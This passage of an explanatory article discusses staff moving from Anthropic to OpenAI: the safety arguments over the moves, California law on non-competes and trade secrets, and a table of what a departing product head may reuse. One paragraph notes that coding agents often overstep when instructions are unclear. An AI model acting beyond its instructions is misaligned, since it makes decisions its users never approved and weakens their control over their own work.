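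Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he had doubts about its effect on the world, which is a counterexample to the claim that believers in safety stay. But he objects to racing, and that objection applies to OpenAI as well. A reader convinced by his letter would be more likely to avoid both companies than to move from one to the other.

Shihipar's reply has a similar weakness. Competition can push companies to copy each other's safeguards, but it can also push them to release products before they are ready, and an engineer who strengthens the second company adds to both pressures. The point about dominance is also hard to apply to one person's job, because Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would still be competing with Anthropic if he had stayed. And the same reply could justify a move to almost any serious competitor, so it does not explain why he chose OpenAI.

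A person's job may matter more than which company they work for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His job is clearly connected to how a model behaves. A marketer at the same company mostly affects how many people use its products, which is good for safety only if the company's success is good for safety.

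Shihipar's work falls somewhere between those two. A tool like AskUserQuestion can prevent mistakes, since coding agents often overstep when instructions are unclear. If he improves how OpenAI's agents decide when to ask, over a billion people could eventually benefit. The user's criticism is stronger if he mainly makes the agents faster.

In an interview recorded around the time of his move, he said he had been using AI to write a game and disliked finding that the model had made design decisions he knew nothing about. According to 爱范儿, he set up a folder called "human" in which all code had to be thoroughly commented and easy to read, so that he could change the design himself while AI handled the underlying code. He also doubted that AI would improve best through research with no people involved, and wanted humans to choose the research directions and allocate computing power.

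These are the opinions of someone who thinks about human control, but they don't settle whether money influenced him. OpenAI has not published his pay, and people rarely change jobs for a single reason. But people who accuse him of greed overlook that Anthropic's remaining employees were becoming millionaires in the same month.

Wu has not publicly answered the same question, and she does not compare the two companies' approaches to safety in any published translation of her announcement.

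### What the law allows

Many American states let employers use non-compete agreements to stop departing managers from joining a rival for a year or so, but California does not. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for partial restraints. A law in force since 2024 extends the ban to agreements signed in other states.

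Wu could therefore move straight from one San Francisco company to the other. The same rule helped Anthropic hire from OpenAI, and it let Wu and Cherny go to Cursor and back.

Employees owe their employer a legal duty of loyalty until their last day. Wu could look for another job in October, but she could not have worked for OpenAI on the side or used her position to steer Anthropic's staff towards it. After leaving, she had more freedom to encourage former colleagues to follow her, though she still could not use confidential records of their pay or performance to do so. California courts have struck down several agreements that forbade former employees from recruiting their colleagues.

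Trade secrets remain protected after an employee leaves. Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. It can be a formula, a customer list or a plan, and it does not have to be written down. A 2016 federal law gives similar protection. Courts can order people to stop using a secret and to pay for the harm, and deliberate theft can be a crime.

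Waymo's case against Uber is Silicon Valley's best-known lawsuit over a departing employee accused of taking trade secrets. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to start a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but was pardoned before serving the sentence.

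Nothing public suggests that Wu or her colleagues did anything similar. To win a case in California, Anthropic would need evidence that she had taken or used particular information, or was threatening to. It could not win just by arguing that someone in her position would inevitably use its secrets. Some other states accept that argument, known as inevitable disclosure, but a California appeal court rejected it in 2002.

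### What a product head can take with her

Wu can use her general skill anywhere. That includes her working methods, such as testing each new model with the same task, and her sense of when a prototype is ready. She can also use anything that Anthropic has made public. The following examples are invented, apart from the features they mention, and show roughly where the limits are:

| What Wu might do at OpenAI | Probable legal position |
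|---|---|
| Suggest that an agent present a plan before it acts, as Claude Code does | Allowed |
| Quote the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode | Allowed |
| Copy Claude Code's private source code | Not allowed |
| Describe an Anthropic product due for release next spring | Not allowed if Anthropic has kept it secret |
| Reveal the discount that a large customer negotiated | Not allowed if the terms are confidential |
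| Reject an idea because a private test at Anthropic showed that it fails | Risky |

Sina notes that Shihipar wrote about Claude Code's tools and workflows on Anthropic's official blog. The information he published there is no longer secret, so he can build a similar way of asking questions at OpenAI, provided he doesn't copy Anthropic's code or infringe a patent.

The last row of the table is the hardest to police. Suppose Anthropic had tested three wordings for a permission prompt and found that users misread two of them, but never published the result. California law can protect knowledge of what does not work, because it saves a competitor from repeating the failed experiment. If Wu's new team proposed one of the two bad wordings, she would know that users had misread it but could not properly give that as her reason for objecting.

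She could suggest that the team run its own test, which would take a week or two and give OpenAI a result it was free to use. She could also stay out of the decision. Companies sometimes keep new recruits off projects closely related to their old jobs for the first several months, but this would be difficult for Wu because her old and new jobs both consist of deciding how agents should work with people. OpenAI has not said whether it set such limits.
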